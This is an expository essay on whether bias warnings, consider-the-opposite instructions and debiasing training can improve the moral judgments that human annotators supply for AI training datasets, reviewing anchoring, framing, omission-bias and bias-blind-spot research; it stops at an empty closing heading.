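# Bias warnings, consider-the-opposite instructions and debiasing training for people who label moral data

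## How moral labels are made and when one counts as biased

Debiasing is any procedure meant to reduce a bias in judgment. Psychologists have studied it since the 1970s, mostly with tasks such as estimating quantities, testing hypotheses and making business decisions. The best-known procedures are warnings, consider-the-opposite instructions and debiasing training. Warnings are statements that a named bias exists and may affect the reader. Consider-the-opposite instructions are requests to think of reasons why one's first judgment could be wrong. Debiasing training teaches people about biases, often with practice problems and feedback, before they make the judgments of interest.

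These procedures could have a new use in artificial intelligence, where researchers and companies pay people to judge moral cases and then train or test models on the judgments. The wording of a case, or its place in the queue, can change those judgments in ways the labelers would not defend. A short debiasing passage would be easy to add to the instructions. Whether it would help depends on what the labeling work involves and on what "biased" means for a judgment that has no agreed right answer.

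### From a case to a label

An annotator, or rater, is a person who assigns labels to cases, or a language model that does so in a person's place. A moral label is the verdict the annotator records, such as "wrong", a score from 1 to 7, or a choice between two answers.

The ETHICS dataset, a collection of more than 130,000 examples, shows how moral labels are usually made. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020), in *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values*, hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. For the part on everyday morality, a worker wrote one scenario in which the narrator does something clearly wrong and another in which the narrator does not. Other workers then relabelled the scenarios, and the researchers discarded those with too much disagreement. They also avoided divisive topics such as mercy killing and capital punishment. ETHICS labels "I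 broke into a building" as wrong, although a firefighter might have a good reason to do it.

Annotators usually get rules about how to read a case. Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026) had people relabel 500 ETHICS items for *Agreement Is Not Alignment*. They told the annotators to judge each scenario as stated, assume ordinary circumstances, add no hypothetical facts, and set aside law and etiquette unless they were directly relevant to the question. Three annotators from a pool of five judged each item.

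Moral labels take different forms. In *MM-SCALE* (2026), annotators see an image, read about an action that could take place there, and rate how morally acceptable it is. In *Reading Books is Great, But Not if You Are Driving!* (2023), five annotators judge each situation as morally appropriate, morally inappropriate or physically impossible, and explain why in writing. Another worker then reviews the explanations, and the researchers discard judgments whose explanation makes no sense.

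Some projects train their annotators before labeling begins. Annotators for *The Moral Foundations Reddit Corpus* (2022) had lectures, readings, discussions and practice rounds. The researchers wanted consistency, but they worried that pushing for agreement would suppress real variation in moral sentiment, so they encouraged annotators not to rely on stereotypes at the expense of their own beliefs. A debiasing instruction that makes labels more uniform carries the same risk.

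### Merging the verdicts

Several people label each case, but a training set often needs one entry per case. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) describes the common solution, which is to treat annotators as voters and store the majority or plurality verdict as a single "hard" label. A soft label instead stores a probability or a share of votes. If three of five annotators call an act wrong, the hard label is "wrong" and the soft label is 0.6.

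The argument for soft labels is that disagreement is informative. According to *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025), persistent disagreement among experts often reflects real ambiguity in the concept they are labelling. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (2025) was a competition for models that learn from disagreement. Entrants had to predict the full distribution of labels for an item in one task and a particular annotator's label in the other.

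Some disagreement over moral labels comes from consistent differences between annotators rather than noise. In *Learning Moral Diversity*, Ren, Mitchell and Roughan (2026) used 35,108 tweets that 23 trained annotators had labelled for moral values such as care, loyalty and purity, with low to moderate agreement. They trained one classifier on the text alone and another that also learned each annotator's habits. The second predicted individual labels much better, with an average F1 score (a measure of accuracy, here out of 100) of 72.8 against 62.6.

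A hard label set by majority vote can magnify a bias that annotators share, while a soft label preserves the bias at its original size. Suppose each annotator says "wrong" with probability 0.45 under a neutral wording and 0.55 under a loaded one. With three independent annotators, the majority verdict is "wrong" about 43% of the time under the neutral wording and 57% under the loaded one. With 101 annotators, the figures are about 16% and 84%, because extra annotators average out random error but not the shared bias. The soft label stays near 0.45 and 0.55 however many annotators there are.

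### Six biases

A bias, in what follows, is a systematic effect on a judgment of a feature that the judge would call irrelevant. An annotator who finds disrespect in more tweets than her colleagues do is not biased in this sense if she would stand by her reading. Ren and colleagues do call such personal leanings biases, and the two uses are easy to confuse. The biases that matter most for moral labels are these:

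- A *framing effect* is a change in judgment caused by describing the same facts in other words. Example: annotators approve of a triage rule that "saves 200 of 600 patients" and object to one that "lets 400 of 600 die".
- An *order effect* is a change in judgment caused by which case came first. Example: a white lie gets a milder score straight after a case of torture than it gets at the start of a session.
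- *Omission bias* is judging harm done by acting as worse than equal harm done by not acting. Example: an annotator condemns a nurse who gives a fatal drug and excuses one who knowingly withholds the antidote, although both wanted the patient dead.
- *Outcome bias* is judging a decision by how it happened to turn out. Example: a doctor's reasonable gamble gets the label "irresponsible" only in the version where the patient dies.
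- *Anchoring* is the pull of a starting value. Example: an annotator who would have scored an act 3 out of 7 gives it a 5 after seeing a colleague's 6.
- *Confirmation bias* is seeking or weighing evidence so that it favours what one already believes. Example: an annotator who decides in the first line that a landlord is greedy reads his later, ambiguous remark as more greed.

In *A Checklist to Combat Cognitive Biases in Crowdsourcing*, Draws, Rieger and colleagues (2021) reviewed three years of papers from a conference on crowd work. They concluded that cognitive biases may often affect the workers, but that researchers typically do not consider these biases as a source of poor data.

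### The missing answer key

For many judgments, researchers can find bias by marking answers right or wrong. In *A User's Guide to Debiasing*, Soll, Milkman and Payne (2015) define a bias as a deviation from an objective standard. They distinguish correspondence-based biases, which are systematic misjudgments of reality, from coherence-based biases, which are logical inconsistencies among a person's own judgments.

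Checking a judgment for correspondence requires a fact to compare it with. In *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field*, Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge (2019) gave business students a case in which the head of a racing team must decide whether to race on a cold day. A careful reader can conclude from the data in the case that engine failure is almost certain. Withdrawing is therefore the better choice, so the researchers could count how many students got it wrong.

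Nobody can check a label about mercy killing against a known correct answer. The obvious substitute is the majority verdict, but Machidon and colleagues, who use it, call it a pragmatic comparison point and not moral ground truth. It is especially bad for studying bias. If the wording sways most annotators the same way, their biased verdict counts as correct and the few who resisted the wording are marked down.

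One could also keep only the cases on which nearly everyone agrees, as the ETHICS dataset does. Those cases almost have an answer key, but they are probably also the ones where wording matters least. Some evidence for this comes from language models. *OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested eight of them for omission bias and found an average rate of about 30% on scenarios that divided a panel of simulated philosophers, against about 12% on a sample of the remaining scenarios. People may not show the same pattern. Still, a researcher who wants to know whether debiasing works on moral labels has to test it on disputed cases, which have no answer key.

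Researchers can still check whether moral labels are coherent, meaning that they do not shift with minor changes in context, without knowing which verdict is right. Milkman, Chugh and Bazerman (2009) list this kind of stability in preferences as one mark of a good decision in *How Can Decision Making Be Improved?*

### The paired-frame test

In a paired-frame test, annotators judge two versions of a case that differ only in an irrelevant feature. If their verdicts on the two versions differ by more than chance would explain, the difference counts as bias.

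Lee and colleagues use a case about a badly injured deer that a friend can put down. In the first version, the friend waits for instructions, and the question is whether you will have him kill the deer. In the second, he will kill it unless someone intervenes, and the question is whether you will stop him. In both versions the deer either dies quickly or goes on suffering, but the versions differ in which happens if you do nothing. A person who cares only about what happens to the deer must therefore answer "yes" to one question and "no" to the other.

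| Have him kill it? | Stop him? | Result for the deer | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Dies in both versions | Consistent |
| No | Yes | Lives on in both versions | Consistent |
| No | No | Lives on in the first, dies in the second | Omission bias |
| Yes | Yes | Dies in the first, lives on in the second | Action bias |

The researcher need not have any opinion about deer. Both consistent rows pass, and they are moral opposites.

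With human annotators there is a practical snag. Someone who sees both versions may notice the trick and answer consistently for the sake of it, so experimenters often show each version to a different group. That design gives up some information. Say that 60 of 100 people answer "no" to the first question, and 45 of another 100 answer "yes" to the second. Both answers keep the deer alive. If everyone had a settled view about the deer, the two shares would match apart from chance, so the gap of 15 points is evidence of bias. In terms of the table, the first share is (no, no) plus (no, yes), the second is (yes, yes) plus (no, yes), and the gap between them is therefore

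share of (no, no) − share of (yes, yes).

A 15-point difference between two groups, each shown a different version of the question, could mean that 15% of people show omission bias and nobody shows action bias, or that 40% show omission bias and 25% show action bias. Comparing the groups measures only the net bias. To count how many individuals are inconsistent, the same annotators have to answer both versions. This is easier to do with language models than with people, because a model can answer each version in a separate conversation.

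Passing the test proves little about whether a verdict is right. An annotator who thinks cruelty to animals never matters will pass every version of the deer case. An annotator who applies the same prejudice to every case will also pass, unless the two versions differ in the thing he is prejudiced about. An instruction that removes the one kind of fault the test detects might therefore leave annotators consistently wrong.

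The word "irrelevant" raises a harder problem. Many people, including many moral philosophers, believe that doing harm is worse than allowing it. Someone who believes this may refuse to order the killing of the deer and also decline to interfere with a friend who has decided on it. Lee and colleagues count her two "no" answers as omission bias, but by the definition above she is not biased, because she has followed a principle that she would defend on reflection. Outcomes raise the same problem. A drunk driver who kills a child and one who gets home safely made the same decision, and people disagree about whether they deserve the same blame (philosophers call this the problem of moral luck). Framing and order effects are easier to call biases, since almost nobody would say that an act is worse because of the case that came before it.

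A difference that seems irrelevant may still carry information. Lee and colleagues describe an adviser who would let a scheduled operation go ahead but would not arrange the same operation if nobody had scheduled it. They stipulate that the patient's condition, the risks and the benefits are the same. In real life, a scheduled operation suggests that a doctor recommended it, and it is sensible to give that some weight. An annotator who forgets the rule against adding facts will look biased even though she is only reading the case as she would a real one.

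A gap in a paired-frame test is good evidence of bias when the annotators themselves agree that the feature being varied should not affect the label. If that feature is the outcome, or whether someone acted or failed to act, a researcher should first ask the annotators whether it should count.

### Fischhoff's four strategies

The usual scheme for sorting debiasing methods comes from the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff's 1982 chapter *Debiasing*. It reviewed four strategies: warning people that a bias is possible, describing its direction, giving some feedback, and training people at length with feedback and coaching. Milkman and colleagues, looking back after 25 years, wrote that the first three had minimal success and that even intensive, personal feedback led to only moderate improvement.

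One paragraph of an annotation guideline is enough to warn moral annotators that the wording of a case may influence them, and to describe the direction of the bias by adding that people tend to judge harmful acts more harshly than equally harmful omissions. Feedback does not fit into a guideline, and it is also more limited for moral labels. Without an answer key, a trainer cannot tell an annotator that her verdict was wrong, only that she gave different verdicts to two versions of one case. Coaching has the same limit, because a coach who goes further is teaching his own moral views.

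Milkman and colleagues include consider-the-opposite, which is not on the list, among the ways of moving people from quick intuition to slower reasoning. The instruction is also short enough to fit in a paragraph.

### What an instruction can change

An instruction can shrink the bias, or it can produce a general shift, which changes the average label but not the gap between the paired versions. It can also change only how sure the annotators feel. In the invented figures below, annotators score how wrong an act is from 1 to 7 and state their confidence. Half of them read version A and half read version B.

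| | Mean score, version A | Mean score, version B | Gap | Mean confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 5.0 | 4.0 | 1.0 | 80% |
| Smaller bias | 4.7 | 4.3 | 0.4 | 80% |
| General shift | 4.4 | 3.4 | 1.0 | 80% |
| Change in confidence alone | 5.0 | 4.0 | 1.0 | 65% |

A researcher who collected only version A would see the score fall by 0.3 in the second row and by 0.6 in the third, and would wrongly conclude that the third row's instruction reduced the bias more, when it did not reduce it at all. The same mistake is possible with yes-or-no answers. An instruction that makes annotators say "yes" more often will reduce the number of (no, no) pairs, but it may do so by turning them into (yes, yes) pairs, which are just as inconsistent. Lee and colleagues therefore report omission bias, action bias and consistency together.

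In the study by Sellier and colleagues, debiasing training changed which option students chose and also lowered their confidence in the choice. In labelling, whether a change in confidence affects the training data depends on how the project records verdicts. A majority vote discards confidence, so annotators who only feel less sure produce the same data as before. If the project asks each annotator for a probability and averages the answers into a soft label, their new doubt changes the label, and the model learns that the act is less clearly wrong.

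## Warning people about a bias, and why they think it affects others more

A warning is easy to add to an annotation guideline, but Fischhoff's review had already found little reason to use one. The psychologists Timothy Wilson and Nancy Brekke offered an explanation in 1994, in *Mental Contamination and Mental Correction*. They used "mental contamination" to mean an unwanted judgment that comes from mental processing a person is unaware of or cannot control. They argued that correcting such a judgment takes several steps, and that a warning helps with only some of them.

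### What a person needs to correct a judgment

*A New Look at Anchoring Effects* (Wilson, Houston and colleagues, 1996) restates the conditions for correcting a bias. People must be aware that the bias has occurred, want to correct it, know which way and how far it pushed them, and have enough control over their responses to make the correction.

Suppose an annotator reads that a landlord "squeezed" his tenants for more rent, and scores the act 6 out of 7 for wrongness. She would have given it a 4 if she had read that he "raised" the rent. To correct the label, she has to suspect that the verb influenced her, care enough to go back, realise that it made her harsher rather than more lenient, know that it raised her score by two points, and manage to judge the act without its influence.

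The labeler has trouble noticing the bias because her 6 feels like a reaction to the landlord, not to a verb. She can learn from a warning in the guideline that wording sometimes sways people, but not in which of her two hundred cases it swayed her. Wanting to correct the bias is easier, and a warning may help with that, although a worker paid by the item has a reason not to reread anything.

Some biases push everyone the same way, so a guideline can state the direction. For example, a colleague's high score pulls other people's scores up. Confirmation bias instead pushes each person towards what they already believed. Heerma van Voss, Yoon and colleagues (2025) make this point in *Debiasing training reduces confirmation bias in national risk analysts* about the experts who estimate a country's risk of floods, wars and pandemics. The same bias can raise one analyst's estimate and lower another's,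 so nobody can correct the forecasts afterwards.

Correcting for the size of the bias is even harder. Suppose a loaded wording adds two points to the scores of half the annotators and nothing to the scores of the rest. If the researcher tells everyone that the average effect is one point, and everyone subtracts one, the mean will be right but every label will be wrong by a point. A researcher who knew the average effect could also subtract it from the data herself, without warning the annotators.

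People cannot correct for an influence when they cannot get back to the state of mind they had before it. Hindsight bias is a clear example, because people who know an answer or an outcome overestimate how much they would have known without it. Fischhoff tested warnings against this bias in a 1977 paper, *Perceived Informativeness of Facts*. He gave people general-knowledge questions with the answers and asked them to respond as they would have done without seeing the answers. They showed the bias, and explaining it to people and asking them to avoid it did not reduce it.

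Those people knew about the bias and its direction, and they had been asked to resist it, but they could not forget the answers. An annotator who has read that the patient died has a similar problem when she tries to judge the doctor's risky decision as if she did not know.

### Seven warnings about an arbitrary number

Wilson and colleagues' study of anchoring is one of the most thorough tests of warnings. They asked 408 psychology students at the University of Virginia, who said they knew little about how many doctors worked in the local town, to estimate the number of physicians listed in the phone book. Most of the students first copied down a high ID number that had nothing to do with doctors and said whether the number of physicians was higher or lower than it.

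One group had no ID number, and another had the number but no warning. The other seven groups had the number and a warning. The researchers told these students that a number in people's heads can influence their later answers, gave an example, and asked them to be careful not to let this happen to them. One group read only that. A second also read the false claim that large numbers make people's estimates too low. A third read the truth, that large numbers make estimates too high, and a fourth read the truth along with a remark that the ID number itself might have this effect. The last three groups read the same warning as the fourth, but later. One read it after copying the number, one after comparing the number with the number of doctors, and one after giving an estimate, which they could then revise.

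Every group that saw the number gave significantly higher estimates than the group that did not. The warned groups did not differ significantly from the group that saw it without a warning, or from each other.

| Group | Mean estimate of doctors |
|---|---|
| No number, no warning | 219 |
| Number, true direction | 487 |
| Number, true direction, ID number mentioned | 539 |
| Number, same warning after copying the ID | 501 |
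| Number, false direction | 641 |
| Number, estimate made before the warning | 745 |

The students in the last row lowered their estimates by a statistically significant amount after reading the warning, but stayed well above 219. People tried to correct but did not go nearly far enough, as one would expect if they had no idea how far their estimates had moved.

The false warning produced the most useful result for anyone drafting a guideline. Students who were falsely warned that large numbers lower estimates gave higher answers than students who read the opposite, 641 against an average of about 509, and the difference was significant in a comparison designed to detect it. Students adjusted for the bias described to them, whether or not they had it. The researchers considered whether students felt obliged to give the answers the instructions seemed to call for, but they doubt it because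 the answers were anonymous. For labels, the distinction may not matter much. If a guideline tells annotators that people judge harmful acts too harshly, some of them will probably go easier on all harmful acts, including those they had not been judging too harshly.

In a test of motivation in the same paper, the researchers promised 58 students a prize of dinner for two for the most accurate answer to one question. For half of them the question was the one about doctors, and for the other half it was how many varieties of rice the world grows. The ID number raised estimates just as much when the prize depended on the answer about doctors. The prize raised everyone's estimates, including those of students who had seen no number, so this was a general shift too. Telling people to be fair does not seem to work better. A plain instruction to be unbiased had no effect in a 1984 experiment by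 Lord, Lepper and Preston on how people weigh evidence.

In an earlier experiment, the researchers asked 116 students how many countries belonged to the United Nations, after showing some of them the number 1,930. Students who said they knew a lot about the subject did resist the number's influence, presumably because they could remember an answer and didn't need to construct one. Annotators may be in a similar position with easy moral cases. Someone who already holds a firm view on torturing prisoners can recall it, while someone who has never thought about rationing dialysis has to form a judgment on the spot from whatever is at hand. If the parallel holds, warnings are most needed in unfamiliar cases but may help least there, because annotators have no existing view to recall.

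These experiments are limited because they used only high anchors and questions with right answers. A number copied from a sheet is also a more unusual source of bias than a loaded verb, and people may be less likely to suspect it.

### Starting values that people supply themselves

In the 2000s the psychologists Nicholas Epley and Thomas Gilovich argued that researchers had been warning people about the wrong kind of anchor. If someone asks you whether the telephone was invented before or after 1920, and then in what year, 1920 is a supplied anchor. If someone asks you at what temperature vodka freezes, you may start from the freezing point of water, which you know is wrong, and adjust downward from that self-generated anchor. In an earlier paper, *Putting Adjustment Back in the Anchoring and Adjustment Heuristic*, they reported that people thinking aloud described adjusting only when the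 anchor was their own.

The difference should matter for warnings. Adjusting away from a self-generated anchor takes effort, and a warned person can put in more. A supplied anchor was thought to work by making people recall information that agrees with it, which extra effort would not undo. Epley and Gilovich (2005), in *When Effortful Thinking Influences Judgmental Anchoring*, reported that warnings and payments for accuracy changed people's answers when the anchors were self-generated but not when they were supplied. The warning experiment had 48 participants in a large train station in the Boston area, who answered six questions with each kind of anchor.

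Labelling involves both supplied and self-generated anchors. A colleague's score on the screen is a supplied anchor. An annotator who thinks "this is a bit like the last one, which I gave a 5" is generating her own. Going by the 2005 result, a warning would help her with her own scores but not with her colleague's, so a project would at least know where to use one.

The result has not held up. Smith and Norris (2019), in *Forewarning Does Not Increase Adjustment From Self-Generated Anchors*, repeated the experiment three times, with 207 students online, 195 students in a laboratory and 197 local residents, about twelve times the original sample in total. They warned people with a story about an estate agent who misprices a house because she is thinking of the last one she priced, and asked them not to anchor too much on the first thing that came to mind. With self-generated anchors, warned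 people adjusted slightly more in one study, slightly less in another and the same in the third. With supplied anchors, the warning made no difference in any study.

Röseler, Bögler and colleagues (2024), in *Need for Cognition, Cognitive Load, and Forewarning do not Moderate Anchoring Effects*, ran three more replications with 657 people in total. Anchoring was robust, and warnings did not change it for either kind of anchor. FORRT's *The Anchoring-and-Adjustment Heuristic*, an entry in a public record of replications, lists a 2021 attempt to replicate a related Epley and Gilovich experiment as an informative failure, with evidence against the idea that warnings increase adjustment from self-generated anchors. The contrary evidence is one experiment with 48 people in a train station, and it would be unwise to base a guideline on it.

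Certainty about which way to adjust is a better-supported explanation for why effort sometimes seems to help and sometimes doesn't. In *The Effect of Accuracy Motivation on Anchoring and Adjustment*, Simmons and colleagues (2010) found that people who wanted to be accurate moved further from an anchor, whether supplied or self-generated, when they were certain which direction to move in. When they were uncertain, motivation did not increase the average distance. This may be because some people adjust up and others down, so their adjustments cancel out in the average. The theory is still unsettled. *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*, a later paper, proposes discarding the current version of the idea that people start at the anchor and stop adjusting too soon, though it predicts that a better model of adjustment will replace it.

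Annotators often can't tell which way to correct for a bias in moral work. An annotator who estimates vodka's freezing point from water's knows to adjust downward, because vodka freezes at a lower temperature. She may well know that a colleague's rating of 6 is higher than the one she would have given. But if she is warned only that the order of cases can affect her, she has to work out whether the torture case she just read made the white lie seem milder or put her in a mood to judge it more harshly.

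### Correcting too far

Wilson and Brekke's 1994 review found no consistent pattern in what happens when people become aware of an influence. In a passage reproduced in Econlib's *Overcoming Bias*, they list studies in which awareness removed the bias and others in which people corrected too little, too much or not at all. Correcting too much was common with priming, in which a recently encountered idea affects a person's next judgment. The judgment normally moves towards the idea, which psychologists call assimilation, but correcting too much can move it away, which they call contrast. People who have just read words about kindness tend to see a stranger as kinder than they otherwise would, but those who realise that the words are on their minds for an arbitrary reason often see him as less kind.

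Earlier studies had mostly compared people who happened to remember the words with people who did not. Strack, Schwarz and colleagues (1993), in *Awareness of the influence as a determinant of assimilation versus contrast*, controlled whether people remembered them, using a task that comes close to moral labelling. Eighty-three students heard ten tones on a tape, each preceded by a word. They marked whether each tone was high or low and wrote down the word. Four of the words meant something like "friendly" or "helpful" for some students, and something like "dishonourable" for the others. Everyone then spent some time circling the numbers on a list that were divisible by seven.

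At this point half the students answered four questions about the tones, such as how many of the words had been adjectives. Nobody suggested that the words could influence anything. All the students then heard a story about Thomas, a research assistant with access to the faculty's offices. His roommate has failed an exam and fears failing it again, which would leave him one last chance before he had to quit. He asks Thomas for some of the exam questions, and Thomas provides them. The students rated how likeable Thomas was on a nine-point scale (higher scores here mean more likeable). The researchers excluded two students who had guessed the study's purpose.

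| | "Friendly" words first | "Dishonest" words first | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reminder | 6.10 | 4.95 | 1.15 |
| Reminder | 5.60 | 6.95 | −1.35 |

Students who had heard the unpleasant words liked Thomas less if they got no reminder, but more if they got one. The researchers had not predicted this reversal, and the reversed bias was, if anything, slightly larger. A separate rating of Thomas as helpful or dishonest showed the same pattern. The students also described Thomas in a sentence of their own, and two judges scored how favourable the sentence was. In these scores, the reminder removed the gap but did not reverse it.

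Averaged over both sets of words in the table, the ratings also rose from about 5.5 without the reminder to about 6.3 with it, although the difference just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. No group heard only neutral words, so we can't tell which cell is closest to what the students would have thought of Thomas unprompted.

Strack and colleagues distinguish two ways to correct a judgment. People can recompute it without the suspect information, or they can keep their impression and adjust their answer to offset the influence they suspect. Recomputing requires other information that the influence hasn't affected. Adjusting requires a belief about the influence's direction and strength, and people who overestimate its strength overcorrect.

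Recomputing and adjusting also affect later judgments differently. Someone who recomputes has a new picture of Thomas, and all her later judgments of him will follow from it. Someone who adjusts changes only her answer to the question she is thinking about, and the original influence can still show up in her answers to other questions. In 1993 the evidence for this was preliminary. Many annotation projects could check for the difference, though, because they collect a score and a written explanation for the same case. If a warning changes the scores but the explanations still describe the landlord as a man who squeezes people, the annotators have probably adjusted the number and kept the impression.

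The students also corrected more for the unpleasant words. The reminder raised ratings by 2.0 points after "dishonest" words and lowered them by only 0.5 after "friendly" ones. This is probably because people expect others to be decent, so a good impression of Thomas seems to need no explanation, while a bad one seems to come from the words. Strack and colleagues point to similar results with mock jurors. In a 1980 experiment by Hatvany and Strack, jurors who saw incriminating evidence and then learned that it was invalid found the defendant less guilty than jurors who had never seen it. If annotators behave like this, a warning about loaded wording will make them correct more for unflattering wording than for flattering wording, and their labels will become more lenient.

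The flexible correction model, which Richard Petty and Duane Wegener developed in the 1990s, explains much of this. Their paper *Flexible Correction Processes in Social Judgment* (1993) questioned the assumption that a context always pulls judgments towards itself and that correction therefore always pushes them away. In the model, people adjust their judgments according to their own theory of how they have been influenced, including the direction and size of the influence. The correction helps if the theory is right, overshoots if it exaggerates the influence, and creates a bias if there was no influence.

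Wilson and colleagues use this idea to explain why people who are warned about a bias barely correct for the influence of an ID number but overcorrect for the influence of a word. People don't expect an ID number to sway their judgment, so they see almost nothing to correct. They find it much easier to believe that hearing the word "dishonest" might affect their view of a stranger.

Unnecessary corrections can do harm even when a warning reduces the bias. Suppose, with invented figures, that half the cases in a queue have loaded wording, which adds one point to the wrongness score, and the rest have neutral wording, which adds nothing. After a warning, annotators subtract a point whenever they suspect the wording, which they do in 80% of the loaded cases and 30% of the neutral ones. The loaded cases now score 0.2 too high on average and the neutral ones 0.3 too low. The gap has fallen from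 1.0 to 0.5, so the warning has halved the bias, but it has also lowered the scores of neutral cases that had been right.

Correction also takes mental effort. In a paper on how people judge products, Meyers-Levy and Tybout (1997) proposed that contrast appears only when people think an influence is inappropriate and try to remove it, and that this depends on how much mental capacity they have to spare. A warning could therefore make an annotator overcorrect in the first hour of a shift but have no effect in the fifth, when she is tired. If the experiment with Thomas is a guide, researchers who show crowd workers a reminder during the task should check whether it has reduced the bias or reversed it.

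### The bias blind spot

People who understand a warning about a bias may still decide that it is meant for others. Psychologists call the tendency to see oneself as less biased than others the bias blind spot. It keeps people from trying to correct their judgments, because they believe those judgments are already sound.

The students who estimated the number of doctors thought the ID number had affected other people more than themselves. After giving their estimates, they rated its effect on themselves and on others, on a scale where 5 meant no effect and higher numbers meant that it had raised the estimate. They gave themselves an average of 5.23 and other people 5.53. Students who said the number had not affected them still estimated 365 doctors on average, compared with 219 in the group that never saw it. Their ratings of themselves were somewhat accurate, since those who reported more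 influence tended to give higher estimates, but the correlation was modest, at 0.26.

The warnings made the blind spot larger, in effect persuading students that anchoring is real but happens to other people. Students rated the effect on others at 5.98 if they read a warning after comparing the numbers and 6.06 if they read it after making their first estimate, both well above the average. Students' ratings of the effect on themselves did not differ between the warnings.

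Emily Pronin, Daniel Lin and Lee Ross named this phenomenon in a 2002 paper, *The Bias Blind Spot*. They described a series of biases to people, who rated themselves as less affected by them than the average American. In another study, Pronin and her colleagues took people who had rated themselves above average on various qualities, had them read that most people do this, and asked whether their ratings had been accurate. Most said their ratings were accurate, and a few said they had been too modest.

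People's tendency to rate themselves as less susceptible to bias than others replicates well, unlike the benefit of warnings about self-generated anchors. A 2021 paper by Chandrashekar and colleagues repeated two of the 2002 studies in three preregistered experiments with 969 people and found the same tendency.

The usual explanation is that people use different evidence to judge bias in themselves and in others. An annotator judges whether a colleague is biased by what he does, such as repeatedly marking landlords as greedy. To judge whether she is biased herself, she looks inward for signs of prejudice, finds none and concludes that she is fair. Heerma van Voss and colleagues explain that people have access to the conclusions of their intuitive judgments but not to the associations that produced them. Her search will therefore find nothing whether or not she is biased.

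Richard West, Russell Meserve and Keith Stanovich reported in 2012 that people with higher cognitive ability had bias blind spots at least as large as other people's, and if anything slightly larger. A project that hires philosophers or doctors to label hard cases should not assume they will be better at spotting their own biases, although they may have other advantages.

Irene Scopelliti and colleagues developed a questionnaire in 2015 to measure how large a person's blind spot is. For each of a series of biases, the respondent rates how much she shows it and how much the average person does, and the difference is her score. On the version that Heerma van Voss and colleagues used, scores run from −6 to 6. Zero means no blind spot, and a positive score means that she thinks she is less biased than others. Scores vary a good deal, but they have little to do with intelligence, traits such as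 conscientiousness or self-esteem, or how biased people actually are. People with larger blind spots took less notice of other people's advice and gained less from training against a different bias.

Those last two findings are a reason to care about the blind spot, even though it does not show who is biased. An annotation guideline is advice, and so is a reviewer's request to look at a case again. The annotators most likely to ignore both may be those who are surest they do not need them.

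People find it easier to see their own biases when somebody else seems to have them. In *People See More of Their Biases in Algorithms* (Begum Celiktutan, Romain Cadario and Carey Morewedge, 2024), participants made decisions that a person's race, age or gender might influence. They then judged how biased the decisions were, which were presented either as their own or as those of an algorithm trained on their decisions. They saw more bias in the decisions they believed were the algorithm's, even when the two sets were identical, and were more willing to correct them. They saw about as much bias in the algorithm as in other people. The difference between how they judged themselves and the algorithm was largest in people with large bias blind spots.

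This fits the introspection account, because nobody can look inside an algorithm and find good intentions there. It also suggests that a labelling project could try training a small model on an annotator's labels, showing her how it treats two differently worded versions of several cases, and asking her whether anything looks wrong, instead of warning her that wording may sway her. However, Celiktutan and colleagues studied social biases such as racial bias, and an annotator might recognise unequal treatment by race much more readily than an effect of wording.

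### Whether a smaller blind spot means less bias

Teaching people about the limits of introspection can shrink the blind spot. In their 2007 paper *Valuing Thoughts, Ignoring Behavior*, Emily Pronin and Matthew Kugler confirmed that people give more weight to inner thoughts when judging their own bias than when judging other people's. Letting observers read another person's thoughts did not remove the blind spot, so the cause is not simply that we know our own minds better than other people's. But after participants learned that much of judgment happens outside awareness, and that introspection can therefore reveal little about it, they stopped claiming to be less biased than their peers.

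Pronin and Kugler measured how biased people thought they were, and a person can change that opinion without changing any of her judgments. The score is the difference between her ratings of her own bias and other people's, so it also falls if she decides that others are less biased than she had thought, even if she has become no more careful. Heerma van Voss and colleagues found that risk analysts and students had smaller blind spots and less confirmation bias after training, but the people whose blind spots shrank most were not the ones whose confirmation bias shrank most.

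An annotator who accepts that she is as biased as everyone else may be readier to take a reviewer's advice, but to correct her labels she also needs to know which ones the wording has affected, and by how much. Without knowing this, she could become less sure of all her labels but change none, which would leave a majority vote the same, or she could change labels that were already right.

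## Asking people to consider the opposite

The main attraction of the consider-the-opposite instruction over a warning is that an annotator does not need to know how far, or in which direction, the wording has moved her verdict. She only has to think of reasons why her first judgment could be wrong.

The usual explanation of why considering the opposite might work starts with memory. Suppose somebody asks you whether the average German car costs more or less than 40,000 marks. According to Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer (2000), in *Overcoming the Inevitable Anchoring Effect*, you answer by testing the possibility that it costs exactly that, and you mostly recall facts that fit, such as the price of a Mercedes. These facts may all be true, but they are one-sided, and they are still fresh when you make your own estimate, so it lands too close to 40,000.

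Something similar may happen to an annotator who reads that a landlord "squeezed" his tenants. When she picks a score, she is thinking of greedy landlords and families who cannot pay, but not that his own costs may have risen. If that is how the wording sways her, she needs to think of the reasons she missed and judge again, rather than subtract anything from her score.

### Being fair and considering the opposite

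The best-known test of the idea is Lord, Lepper and Preston's *Considering the opposite* (1984). They attributed several biases in how people judge each other and social questions to people's failure to consider possibilities that conflict with their current beliefs, a failing Francis Bacon had noticed centuries earlier. They ran two experiments with 150 people in all.

In 1979, Lord, Ross and Lepper gave students who favoured capital punishment and students who opposed it the same two studies, one suggesting that executions deter murder and one suggesting that they do not. Each side found fault with the unwelcome study and came away more convinced of its own view. In a 1984 experiment, Lord and Lepper asked some readers of such studies to be as objective and unbiased as possible, like a judge or juror. They asked others to check, at each step, whether they would have given the same study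 the same rating if its results had favoured the other side.

The other experiment was about how people test their impressions of someone's personality. People checking whether a stranger is an extravert tend to ask questions suited to extraverts, such as how she would liven up a party. Almost anyone's answer will sound extraverted, so the test confirms the impression whether or not it is true.

In two experiments, the researchers used explicit instructions and materials that made the opposite possibility more prominent to get people to consider the opposite. In both experiments, this corrected the bias more than asking people to be as fair and unbiased as possible.

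The comparison also addresses the worry that people who consider the opposite are only giving the answers they think the experimenter wants. An instruction to be fair makes it at least as plain what the experimenter wants, but it had less effect. This is likely because of the bias blind spot. People who already believe they are being fair see no reason to change when asked to be fair, but they probably had not asked themselves about the other side.

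The first experiment concerned a moral controversy, but participants judged the quality of research. A person can check such a judgment by asking whether she would have rated the study the same way if the same method had produced the opposite result, since the result should not affect the study's quality. An annotator judging a moral case has to choose which feature to change, and there is seldom one as obvious as a study's result.

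### Arguments against a price

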